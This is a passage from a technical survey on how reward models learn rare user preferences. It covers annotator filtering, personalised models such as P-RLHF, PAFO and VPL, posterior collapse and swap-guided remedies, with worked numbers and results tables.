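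*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, explicitly counts both mistakes and subjective differences as "minority preferences" and reduces their influence so that the model better matches the general public. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a reward model for a known minority. It keeps only the comparisons in which the group's label contradicts a general reward model, which are about a third to a half of the data. This preserves the group's distinctive preferences but also its mistakes, since an annotator who carelessly picks an inaccurate answer also contradicts the general model.

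### Excluding annotators who disagree

*HelpSteer2* (2024) removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most. Together with other quality checks, this excluded about half of all annotations, although the paper acknowledged that some differences came from individual preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) again kept the three closest judgements and dropped any comparison on which even those three were far apart, on the grounds that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something.

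Agreement figures calculated after such filtering are hard to interpret. If five people choose between two answers, at least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement even if everyone flipped coins. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale, which weakens the effect, and report an agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. They credit the filtering as well as strict recruitment and quality control. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.39 on HelpSteer2's ratings with the disagreements left in. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of annotation practice, argues that developers get high agreement scores by removing divergent annotators or labels.

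Some annotators who disagree are careless, and a developer who keeps everyone will train on their labels. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common filters can find them. They searched 22 datasets for ones that still contained known spammers' answers and found two that suited the test. In one, 123 people rated how harmful conversations were, and the dataset's creators identified 19 of the raters (15%) as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of whom (19%) were spammers.

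Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by three standard reliability scores and removed the lowest-ranked. In the survey, removing people by any of the scores classified them no more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of those removed were honest at every cut-off. On the harmfulness ratings, two of the scores helped, but they worked best when only 2% to 4% of annotators were removed. Removing more than about 5% moved the average rating away from that of the honest annotators, whichever method was used.

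The filters failed because they are built on the assumption that spammers answer randomly. Most of the real spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A person who always clicks the most popular answer often agrees with others, so a filter based on agreement keeps her and removes a careful dissenter. Comparisons between two chatbot answers offer some protection, because if the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left, someone who always clicks left will agree with others only about half the time. The two datasets contain ratings and survey answers, so no one has yet measured how often these filters remove dissenters from pairwise comparisons.

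A better check uses evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed preference. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using questions with known answers and records of how long annotators spend on each task. In the medical case, the developer could add pairs in which one answer gives a dangerous dose. The 50 annotators who like blunt answers would pass, while annotators who click at random would fail about half of them.

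Annotators' explanations can also help distinguish a rare preference from an error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a hate-speech dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. On posts near the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive", annotators who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as those who chose the same one (0.586 against 0.568, a difference well within chance). They had apparently relied on the same words but applied different thresholds for "hateful". The dataset had three annotators per post and no background information about them, so it could not be used to separate cultural differences from personal ones.

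Statistical models that estimate spam and group disagreement together are promising but weakest when groups rarely disagree. *NUTMEG* (2025) reports that its model overestimates the rate of disagreement in this case, and that spam makes the error worse. Some items may also have too few minority annotators for these models to distinguish a real difference from spam.

### When a preference is legitimate

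Showing that a preference is not a mistake doesn't show that a developer should respect it. Saravanan and colleagues state that persistence cannot settle whether a developer should. Calling a rare preference "legitimate" can mean that it is consistent over time, that the person would still hold it on reflection, or that acting on it does not harm others. How much data can settle depends on which of these is meant.

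Consistency is the easiest to measure. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" judgements were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a weak preference needs more repeated judgements than a strong one. Changes in judgement are harder to interpret than to measure. A patient might want reassurance on the day of a diagnosis and blunt odds a month later. A retest would count her as inconsistent, though both preferences make sense.

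Reflection is harder to test. A developer could show the 50 annotators what doctors say for and against blunt answers and then ask them again. The developer would learn how many changed their minds, but not whether they had thought better of their choice or had given in to a persuasive text, unless it had first decided what counts as fair information and enough time to think. The results also would not determine whether the considered choice should override what a person wants when she asks the question.

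Data can show how other people are affected when a chatbot follows a preference. A blunt medical answer mostly affects the person who asked for it, whereas answers that demean an ethnic group harm others, even though the preference for them may be just as stable and considered. Deciding how much harm outweighs a preference is a value judgement. Polling annotators on what is harmful doesn't avoid that judgement, since the hate-speech annotators disagreed on that question.

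Maximising average satisfaction is also a value judgement, and it requires knowing the average reward across users. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons do not reveal this average. Even setting a spam filter's cut-off involves a value judgement, because the developer has to decide how many honest dissenters it is acceptable to remove for each careless annotator caught. Test questions can help to estimate how many a given filter removes.

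## When the model knows who is judging, common preferences are still learned better

A developer who records which annotator made each choice can give the reward model a separate adjustment for annotators who prefer blunt answers, so that it can represent both preferences. Whether the model learns the rarer preference can still depend on how many people hold it, because training often penalises such adjustments and a small group's comparisons may not outweigh the penalty.

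### A small group against a penalty

In an example with invented numbers, majority members choose the reassuring answer in one medical pair 90% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Minority members choose the blunt answer 90% of the time, so their correct margin is −2.2. The model gives them a margin of 2.2 + u, where 2.2 is a fixed part that all users share and u is the minority's own offset.

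To keep offsets small, the developer adds a ridge penalty of (c/2)u² to the average loss per comparison. If the minority contributes a share e of the comparisons, the gradient with respect to u is

e(σ(2.2 + u) − 0.1) + cu

The minority's margin changes sign when the offset reaches −2.2. The gradient at that point is 0.4e − 2.2c. Training pushes the margin below zero only if the gradient is positive, so the model learns the minority's sign only if e exceeds about 5.5c. With c = 0.01, the threshold is a share of 5.5%.

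| Minority's share | Offset learned | Margin for the minority | Predicted chance of choosing the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.71 | 1.48 | 19% |
| 5% | −2.11 | 0.09 | 48% |
| 10% | −2.72 | −0.52 | 63% |
| 20% | −3.23 | −1.04 | 74% |

The correct prediction is 90% in every row. For a 5% group, the model's prediction moves far from the 10% that the shared part alone would give, but the margin still has the majority's sign, so the model still favors the response the majority prefers.

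The threshold depends on the assumptions. In real training the shared part would move slightly towards the minority, which would lower the threshold. A developer with more data can also use a smaller c, and at c = 0.001 the model learns the correct sign even for a 1% group. The assumption that matters most is that the whole minority shares one offset. If each user has her own offset and penalty, the condition depends on the number of comparisons she made rather than the size of the group. Rarity can then do harm only through the layers that all users share, which may never learn a feature that few users need. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* gives a theoretical condition for such models to learn efficiently: the users' weights must together cover every direction in which a change in rewards could change the best answer.

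The illustration simplifies a real design. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced P-RLHF in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It can represent each user by a shared embedding plus an individual offset, which the language model receives as extra input before the prompt. In one test, they relabelled comparisons of Reddit summaries so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. Compared with standard DPO, the personalised version raised accuracy in predicting the minority's choices from 25.1% to 94.4%, and the majority's from 74.8% to 89.3%.

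Conditioning can therefore work very well, but the circumstances were favourable. The three minority annotators supplied 6,692 comparisons, 29% of the training data, and length is a very simple basis for a preference. For annotators absent from training, the model could use only the shared embedding and was right 55% of the time, the same as standard DPO.

For real annotators, pulling individual estimates towards the average improved predictions for most people and worsened them for some. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. He estimated how each of 1,394 raters used the rating scale, then pulled the estimates towards the population average, more strongly for people with few ratings. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.58% compared with applying one correction to everyone. Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters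 and got worse for 28.1%, and Raj recommends a separate audit of minority raters where unusual ratings matter for policy. His offsets raise or lower all of a person's scores together, so they cancel out of every margin, and the share of choices predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often shrinkage gives someone's margin the wrong sign.

### Accuracy and popularity

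Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how accuracy depends on the popularity of a user's preferences. They simulated users on two datasets.

In Personal-LLM, each prompt comes with eight answers, each scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model. For each prompt, the user prefers the answer with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. The researchers created 100 users with 20 training and 20 test comparisons each. They defined a user's support rate as the average share of other users who would make the same choices, and called the 15 users with the lowest rates the minority. They drew each user's weights from a distribution that puts nearly all the weight on one reward model, so the 100 users probably represent only about ten distinct tastes.

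In DSP, each prompt has five answers in different styles, and each of 500 users always prefers one style. 60% of the users prefer the academic style and 25% the business style. The entertainment, literature and "normal" styles are the minority preferences, with 5% of users each. Each comparison pairs the answer in the user's preferred style with one of the other four, chosen at random.

The researchers compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with three personalised designs: variational preference learning (VPL), which is the latent-variable method of Poddar and colleagues; P-RLHF; and group preference optimisation (GPO), which has no user-specific parameters. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a separate network to predict a group's preferences from a few examples. At each training step they picked a group, showed the network some of that group's examples,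 and adjusted the network to better predict the others. On opinion surveys, GPO adapted to 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries better than prompting or fine-tuning did.

Besides accuracy, the PAFO experiments measured inequality between users in three ways:

- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of users' accuracies divided by their mean.
- The Gini coefficient is the average difference in accuracy between two users, divided by twice the mean.
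- The slope comes from a straight line fitted to users' accuracies against their support rates. A slope of 0.68 on DSP means that the model is about 37 percentage points more accurate for a user whose style has 60% support than for one whose style has 5%.

| Dataset and method | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Variation | Gini | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM: Bradley-Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 0.192 | 0.102 | 0.77 |
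| Personal-LLM: VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 0.217 | 0.117 | 0.74 |
| Personal-LLM: GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.80 |
| Personal-LLM: P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 0.146 | 0.078 | 0.52 |
| DSP: Bradley-Terry | 31.5% | 78.8% | 0.274 | 0.142 | 0.68 |
| DSP: VPL | 30.9% | 77.2% | 0.278 | 0.144 | 0.66 |
| DSP: GPO | 33.7% | 78.2% | 0.258 | 0.133 | 0.64 |
| DSP: P-RLHF | 69.7% | 78.4% | 0.151 | 0.082 | 0.24 |

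On DSP, three of the four methods did worse than a coin flip for the minority. This happens because a model that ignores the user ranks the styles the same way for everyone, with academic first and business second. Half of a minority user's comparisons pair her favourite style with one of those two, and the model gets them wrong. The other half pair it with another rare style, and the model gets about half of those right, so its overall accuracy is about 25%.

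VPL and GPO came close to this figure and were within two or three points of the Bradley-Terry model on both groups. They had information about the user but predicted almost as if they did not. VPL's latent variable can end up carrying no information.

P-RLHF more than doubled the minority's accuracy, probably because it gives each user her own parameters. A literature lover's 20 comparisons adjust her embedding, and majority users' comparisons can't adjust it back. VPL and GPO instead have to learn one procedure for turning any user's record into predictions, and they learn it from a population in which a fixed ranking already works for most people. GPO's original training procedure protected small groups by sampling every group equally often, but that protection disappears when each "group" is a single user, because most of the users sampled then have common tastes. *Using Context Is Not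 Enough* (2026) argues that a model that only reads a user's past comparisons may fail to capture which kinds of answer she prefers over others, and proposes updating the model on those comparisons instead.

The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of embeddings. The P-RLHF results are identical to those of the base model that Zhao and colleagues built their method on, and that method also puts some of the user's previously liked answers in the prompt. P-RLHF may have benefited from both.

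Even with embeddings, the minority remained 8.7 points behind the majority on DSP and 19 points behind on Personal-LLM. The DSP figure may also overstate what the model learned about individuals. A model that could detect only that a user was outside the mainstream would rank the three rare styles above the two common ones. That ranking would get half of the user's comparisons right, and guessing would get half of the rest, for a total of 75%. P-RLHF's 69.7% is below that, so average accuracy across the three types cannot show whether it distinguishes someone who likes literature from someone who likes entertainment.

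### Training specialists and merging them

The PAFO method tries to close the remaining gap with a single final model:

1. Train a personalised model on all comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Because the majority supplies most of the data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on minority comparisons alone, which produces a minority specialist.
3. For every training comparison, calculate the margin using the specialist for that user's group.
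4. Start the final model as a copy of a minority specialist, and train it on everyone's comparisons to reproduce the specialists' margins, converted to probabilities. Keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the actual choices as a second objective.

Training one model to reproduce the outputs of another is called distillation. In the medical case, the minority specialist might score the blunt answer 2 points higher for one of the 50 users, which sets a target of 88%. For one of the 950, the majority specialist might score it 2 points lower, which sets a target of 12%. Because the final model never receives a group label, it has to use embeddings and histories to tell the two users apart.

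Distillation also adjusts how much each group influences the final model's updates. A comparison's influence is proportional to the difference between the probabilities that the specialist and the final model give the chosen answer, so it is large when the final model's probability is well below the specialist's and zero when the two match. Zhao and colleagues prove that the combined update tends to help all groups at once. Their proof assumes that the specialist always gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the final model does. A specialist that makes mistakes will not always meet this condition.

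They compared the method with two simpler remedies, both added to the personalised model. Reweighting, which is also commonly used for small groups in image classification, multiplies the loss on minority comparisons by a constant. Regularisation adds a penalty for differences between users' reward distributions.

| Dataset and method | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy | Variation | Gini | Slope |
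|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM: regularisation | 71.3% | 90.1% | 0.143 | 0.078 | 0.46 |
| Personal-LLM: reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 0.136 | 0.074 | 0.47 |
| Personal-LLM: PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.133 | 0.070 | 0.42 |
| DSP: regularisation | 69.1% | 79.0% | 0.147 | 0.080 | 0.25 |
| DSP: reweighting | 72.7% | 76.4% | 0.137 | 0.076 | 0.17 |
| DSP: PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.17 |

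PAFO had the highest minority accuracy on both datasets. On Personal-LLM, its lead over reweighting, 75.0% to 73.3%, is too small to mean much. The minority's test set has 15 users with 20 comparisons each, so the difference is 5 comparisons out of 300. On DSP the lead is again 1.7 points, but reweighting lowered majority accuracy by two points and PAFO did not.

The test of reweighting was weak, however. It covered only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, but a 15% minority would need a weight of 5.7 to have the same total influence as the other 85%. The reported result also came from the setting with the best majority accuracy among those that improved fairness. A larger weight might have helped the minority more but lowered majority accuracy further.

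The measures of variation do not distinguish the better methods well. Each user has only 20 test comparisons, so measured accuracy would vary between users even if the model were equally good for everyone. At PAFO's average accuracy of 78% on DSP, chance alone would produce a coefficient of variation of about 0.12, not far below the measured 0.131.

On its own, the minority specialist predicted 82.7% of the minority's choices on DSP, 13 points more than the model trained on everyone, but only 49.4% of the majority's, compared with 78.4% for the joint model. On Personal-LLM, it predicted 86.7% of the minority's choices and 74.5% of the majority's. The minority's comparisons thus contained a good deal of information that joint training did not use. PAFO recovered about a third of the specialist's gain on each dataset.

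Switching between specialists was necessary for that recovery. When the researchers distilled only the majority's model into the minority specialist, minority accuracy fell back to 71.3% on Personal-LLM and 69.6% on DSP, about where it had started. Replacing distillation with further ordinary training gave 73.7% on Personal-LLM and 67.4% on DSP. The Personal-LLM result is only four comparisons short of PAFO's, so the evidence for distillation itself comes mainly from DSP.

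### Whether the improvement is Pareto

Zhao and colleagues call the result a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one group gains and none loses. Compared with P-RLHF, both groups gained on both datasets, although the majority's gain on DSP was only 0.3 points. Compared with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the majority on DSP lost 0.04 points, or three or four comparisons out of 8,500. The result is therefore not strictly a Pareto improvement over that model, but the loss is too small to matter. Regularisation did slightly better for the DSP majority, at 79.0%.

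Reweighting also meets the definition on Personal-LLM, where it raised accuracy over P-RLHF by 3.0 points for the minority and 0.8 points for the majority. Simple remedies therefore don't always help one group at the other's expense.

A more serious problem is that the definition applies to every group, but the results combine five preference types into two. Average accuracy for the three rare styles could rise even if it fell for one of them, and the business style, with 25% of users, could lose accuracy while the academic style gained. Ruling this out would require separate accuracies for all five types.

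### One minority user among eight

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of eight methods, had more mixed results. It defines a minority user as someone for whom a majority vote predicts fewer than half of their choices. Of its three datasets, only a version of Personal-LLM with eight simulated users contained such a user, and the majority vote correctly predicted 33% of that user's choices.

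| Method | Average accuracy for the other seven | Accuracy for the minority user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 77% | 35% |
| User's identity added to the prompt as text | 79% | 36% |
| VPL | 77% | 35% |
| User embeddings, as in P-RLHF | 88% | 57% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 71% |
| GPO | 71% | 81% |

Adding the user's identity to the prompt raised accuracy by one point for the minority user and by 11 points for each of two others. Embeddings helped her much more, but a model of her own would still have been more accurate for her. Sharing a model raised accuracy for the other seven users by six points on average and lowered hers by 14. Users benefit from a shared model when it is also trained on data from people with similar tastes, and nobody shared hers.

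GPO did best for her and failed for two of the others, with accuracies of 46% and 49%. Its result in the PAFO experiments was the opposite, so those experiments do not show that methods which read a user's record always favour common preferences. Dong and colleagues had far more training data per user, and their minority user made up an eighth of the population. Because there was only one such user, the result may also depend on her particular tastes.

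Conditioning can fail even when no group is rare. Their P-SOUPS dataset has six simulated users in three pairs with directly opposed preferences. Even with 50,000 training examples, GPO was right 51% of the time and the model with identities in the prompt 50%, while embeddings reached 86%. The failures of GPO and VPL on DSP may therefore be due more to a general difficulty with opposed preferences than to the size of the minority. The gap that remains with embeddings is better evidence of the effect of imbalance, because conditioning worked there.

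Dong and colleagues also warn that personalisation can damage judgements that users should agree on, such as those about safety. On P-SOUPS, training separate models for each user lowered accuracy from 92% to 82% on a standard safety test and from 84% to 77% on a reasoning test. But accuracy fell further, to 70% and 58%, with an ordinary model trained on the same data. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the training data.

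### From simulated users to people

Simulated users make a rare preference unusually easy to learn. They never misread an answer or contradict themselves, so each of their 20 comparisons is reliable evidence. In Personal-LLM they also compare only the answers they like most and least. A real minority's choices would contain mistakes, and the developer would have to work out who belongs to the minority before training a specialist. PAFO still beat P-RLHF when the researchers set the minority's share at 10% or 20% instead of 15%, but they again used exact knowledge of every user's preferences to divide the users.

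The real annotators in the study by Dong and colleagues do not show how well minority preferences are learned, because none of them was a minority user. They were the five most active annotators of a Reddit summary dataset, and a majority vote predicted between 81% and 87% of each one's choices. The personalised methods therefore had little disagreement to learn from.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on a larger group of people. They used the P-RLHF approach to train a chatbot on preferences from PRISM. Two years after giving those preferences, 530 of the original participants returned to talk to it and three other chatbots without knowing which was which. Based on the first answers, they chose the personalised chatbot 31.8% of the time and one trained on everyone's pooled preferences 28.5%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised one 1.5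 points higher on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit thus came from training on a diverse population, and tailoring added little on average. These averages don't show whether people with rare preferences gained more or less than others. The chatbots' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what a reward model learned, since *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) argues that training a chatbot can underserve some users even when an accurate reward model exists for each of them.

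The participants' preferences were fairly stable. When they were shown the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. This supports PAFO's assumption that preferences are fixed.

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's background and stated preferences. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their overall ranking of the four chatbots matched that of the real participants. But they picked the individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they read the person's actual conversations instead, they picked the favourite 40% of the time but swapped the top two chatbots in the overall ranking. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The users in PAFO follow fixed formulas instead of imitating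 particular people, so this test doesn't measure their accuracy. It does show that a simulated population can reproduce the overall ranking while getting most individuals' favourites wrong.

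## How a reward model comes to ignore its user variable

Variational preference learning (VPL) gives a reward model a record of each user's past choices, but in the PAFO experiments it did no better on rare styles than a model that treats all users alike. One possible explanation is posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces nearly the same latent variable for every user and the scorer does not use it, so the model works like an ordinary reward model.

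### From past choices to a score

Poddar and colleagues built the language-model version of VPL as follows:

1. A language model converts each prompt and answer into an embedding.
2. For each of up to eight past comparisons by one user, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected answer.
3. An attention layer merges the results into a normal distribution over the latent variable z, with a mean and a standard deviation for each of its 512 or 1,024 dimensions.
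4. The training program draws a value of z from this distribution.
5. A second network, the scorer or decoder, combines z with the embedding of a new answer and produces a score.

The random draw is unnecessary after training. The reimplementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) sets the variance to zero, so z is the mean.

Training minimises

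loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + β × KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on a new comparison by the same user. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this user, p is the prior (the distribution for a user about whom nothing is known), and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, the penalty is

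KL(q ‖ p) = ½ × Σ (μ² + s² − ln s² − 1)

where μ and s are the encoder's mean and standard deviation, and the sum runs over the dimensions. It is zero only if μ = 0 and s = 1 everywhere, and z is then pure noise. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) defines posterior collapse as this state, in which the posterior equals the prior.

### The price of marking a rare type

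The penalty is an obvious possible cause, because it adds to the loss for every bit of information about the user. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much it adds for a small group.

Of the 1,000 annotators, 5% prefer blunt medical answers, and everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time. By a standard result in information theory, the average penalty per user is at least the amount of information that z carries about users. Marking each user's type with certainty therefore costs at least

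−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 = 0.199 nats

times β (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). An actual encoder would pay more. If it left the 950 at the prior and moved the mean of the 50 to 4 in one dimension, the average cost would be 0.05 × 8, or 0.40 nats.

The gain is the group's share, times the number of comparisons predicted per user, times the improvement in log-likelihood. A model that ignores the user predicts a blunt choice with probability 0.14. Knowing the type improves the log-likelihood of a minority member's choice by 1.46 nats on average, which contributes 0.05 × 1.46 = 0.073 per comparison. Slightly better predictions for the majority add 0.007. Marking the type pays if the total gain exceeds β times the price:

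| Share of the rarer type | Minimum price, before multiplying by β | Gain per comparison | Largest β at which marking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.31 |

The last column assumes one predicted comparison per penalty, as in the loss above. Its values fall only slowly as the type gets rarer, because marking a rare type also adds little to the penalty.

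Real comparisons often don't concern directness. If only one in ten did, the limit on β for the 5% type would drop to 0.04. But developers who train language models this way use far smaller values. Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 on one dataset and to zero on another, and the main study of collapse used values between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. At the top of that range, the penalty for marking the 5% type is only six millionths of a nat, so if a model fails to mark a type there, something other than the penalty must be the cause.

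### Collapse in practice

That study is *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kim and Kim, who describe it as the first to report posterior collapse in preference learning. It tested VPL on simulated users from two sources. In Pets, two types of user agree on the best and the worst of four animals but disagree about dogs and cats. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about one of these qualities and picks the answer that scores higher on it. One version has two types of user, and the other has all four.

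To detect collapse, Kim and Kim counted active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies between users with a variance above 0.005. With zero active units, the encoder's output hardly depends on who is judging. They trained VPL on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters:

| Share of units active in VPL | β = 0.0000003 | β = 0.000003 | β = 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B model | 0% | 88% | 14% |
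| Two types, 8B model | 0% | 91% | 91% |
| Four types, 3B model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four types, 8B model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the two-type dataset, the weakest penalty was the only setting that left both models with no active units. This suggests that the penalty on information did not cause the collapse, because the weakest penalty should then have been the safest.

Active units did not guarantee a useful variable either. At the middle setting, the encoder's output varied from user to user, but VPL predicted the two-type users' choices only about as accurately as ordinary Bradley-Terry models did (62.4% against 62.3% with the 3B model, and 62.7% against 62.6% with the 8B model). The active-units measure also depends on scale. It would count a dimension as inactive if users' means differed by tiny amounts, even though a scorer could in principle magnify the differences.

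Kim and Kim propose two causes. First, choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so the encoder's output is unreliable early in training and the scorer learns not to use it. Second, the scorer receives the full prompt and answer, and can predict many choices from them without z.

The second cause has a limit, because the text of an answer can show that most people will like it but not which of two people with opposite tastes is judging. Where users disagree, only z provides that information. The two causes are therefore more convincing together. The scorer first learns the judgements that users share, because these are easy to predict, and then gains little from using a noisy z for the rest.

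Once the scorer disregards z, the users' choices no longer influence the encoder's training. Only the penalty still does, so even a tiny one can pull the encoder's output to the prior. Kim and Kim observed this pattern in a VPL run, where the encoder's means and variances differed from the prior at first and then drifted towards it.

They also tested how the encoder responds to a user with the opposite taste. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a user's past comparisons from Pets and fed the reversed record to the encoder. With the 3B model, the reversal flipped the sign of the means and left the variances almost unchanged. With the 8B model, neither changed, so the encoder's output was the same for a dog lover and a cat lover.

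### Whether larger models are to blame

On Pets, VPL predicted 99.7% of choices correctly with the 3B model and 75.3% with the 8B model. This fits the idea that a more powerful scorer needs the user variable less, but the evidence is weak. The two models come from different Llama releases, and each supplies the embeddings for the encoder as well as the scorer, so the comparison cannot show which part failed. The 8B result is still well above the 60.7% of an ordinary model, which suggests that the scorer used z to some extent, at least in the runs behind that average.

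Other results suggest the opposite. On the two-type dataset, the 8B model kept 91% of its units active at the same setting where the 3B model kept 14%. In Poddar and colleagues' own two-type test, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 76.4% and the much smaller GPT-2 scored 74.8%.

What the base model can already predict may matter more than its size. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, trained two small models, with half a billion and 2 billion parameters. The smaller one already leaned strongly towards one of the two answers, which left little for z to explain. As an extra remedy, they randomly switched off the base model's own prediction half of the time during training, so that on those steps the prediction had to come from z. The larger model did not need this.

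The amount of disagreement in the data probably matters too, because a model gains less from the user variable when users agree more often. Poddar and colleagues removed every comparison on which their two user types agreed, and an ordinary model then scored 49.8%, no better than guessing. In Kim and Kim's two-type data, an ordinary model scored 62.3%. If the types were equally common, it could reach that score only if they agreed on at least about a quarter of the comparisons.

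### Guiding the encoder with mirrored users

Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning, turns their test into a training method. For every user, it creates a fictitious user with all choices reversed. It then changes VPL in three ways.

- An extra loss pushes the two users' means in opposite directions and keeps their variances alike.
- A series of transformations, called a flow, reshapes the encoder's normal distribution into a more flexible one. Each step shifts and rescales z. Only the information that changes sign under the reversal controls the shift, and only the information that stays the same controls the scale.
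- The latent variable rescales and shifts the answer's embedding before scoring, instead of merely sitting beside it as an additional input.

This table gives the accuracies at β = 0.000003:

| Dataset and model | Ordinary model | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
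| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

On the four-type dataset, the method gained 4.5 points over VPL with the smaller model and 5.1 with the larger one, and added at most about 2% to computing time. On the two-type dataset it gained about one point. The gains depend on having enough past comparisons from each user. With two to four instead of up to eight, the method reached 58.1% on the four-type dataset, against 56.9% for VPL.

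The mirror loss was not enough by itself. With the 8B model on four types, adding it to plain VPL left accuracy at 57.2%, with no active units. The flow alone reached 59.1%, and the two together reached 62.1%.

One reason may be that a mirror user reverses every preference. In the medical example, the mirror image of a typical annotator prefers blunt answers, but also inaccurate and muddled ones. An encoder could satisfy the loss perfectly by using accuracy alone to tell the two apart. Since every real annotator prefers accurate answers, it would then produce the same output for the 950 and the 50. The method makes z sensitive to a user's choices in general, but doesn't single out the choices that distinguish a small group.

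### Whether rarity makes collapse worse

VPL collapsed in the UltraFeedback experiments even though the user types appear to have been equally common. Kim and Kim list 55,636 training samples for two types and 111,272 for four, which is 27,818 per type in both cases.

Rare types probably fare worse, although this is an inference. In the illustration above, marking a type that makes up half the users reduces the loss by 0.368 nats per comparison, while marking a 5% type reduces it by 0.080. Both gains are much larger than the penalty, but the smaller one gives the encoder and the scorer a weaker signal, which noise can more easily obscure. The scorer can also do well without z for longer when the type is rare, because the majority's ranking is right for 95% of users.

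Users are also harder to tell apart when the topic they disagree on is rare. If one past comparison in ten concerns directness, a random sample of eight contains none with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. No encoder could recognise one of the 50 from such a sample. Pets avoids this problem because every past choice shown to the encoder is between dogs and cats. Poddar and colleagues reduced it by asking users to label the pairs that would reveal the most about their type. In simulated robot tasks, this performed as well as asking random questions but needed only half as many.

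Koo and colleagues did vary how common each type was. They studied federated learning, in which a shared model learns from data that stay on users' devices. Some devices held only helpfulness comparisons and others only harmlessness comparisons. They argue that VPL collapses in this setting because each device has too little data to outweigh the penalty, which they set at a much higher β of 0.01. Their results suggest a partial failure, in which the variable helped with known users but did not generalise to new ones. With ten devices and equal groups, a chatbot trained with federated VPL beat the untrained one on helpfulness 62% of the time, compared with 49% for a method with a single shared reward model. For devices absent from training, the two methods were nearly level, at 49% and 48%.

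Koo and colleagues' method replaces the fixed prior with a weighted mixture of the distributions inferred for other devices, and pulls each device's z towards one of two reference points. It reached 63% on new devices. When devices with helpfulness data made up 20% of the total instead of 80%, the method's helpfulness win rate fell from 68% to 65%. The harmlessness win rate fell by a similar amount when devices with harmlessness data were the minority. Each evaluation used at most 30 answers, so a three-point drop is about one answer. Koo and colleagues did not report results for plain VPL on the unequal splits, so the experiment cannot show whether collapse gets worse when one group of devices is rarer.

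The server assigns the reference points by balanced clustering, which could work against a small group. If it splits ten devices into two clusters of five, and only two devices belong to the rarer type, three majority devices have to share that type's reference point.

### Other latent variables

Some later designs replace the continuous variable with a choice from a fixed list of codes. *Latent Preference Coding* (2025) trains a set of code vectors, each meant to stand for one factor behind people's preferences, and predicts the prior probability of each code from the prompt. Two users who type the same medical question get the same prior, so this kind of design needs more information about the user to serve the 50 differently.

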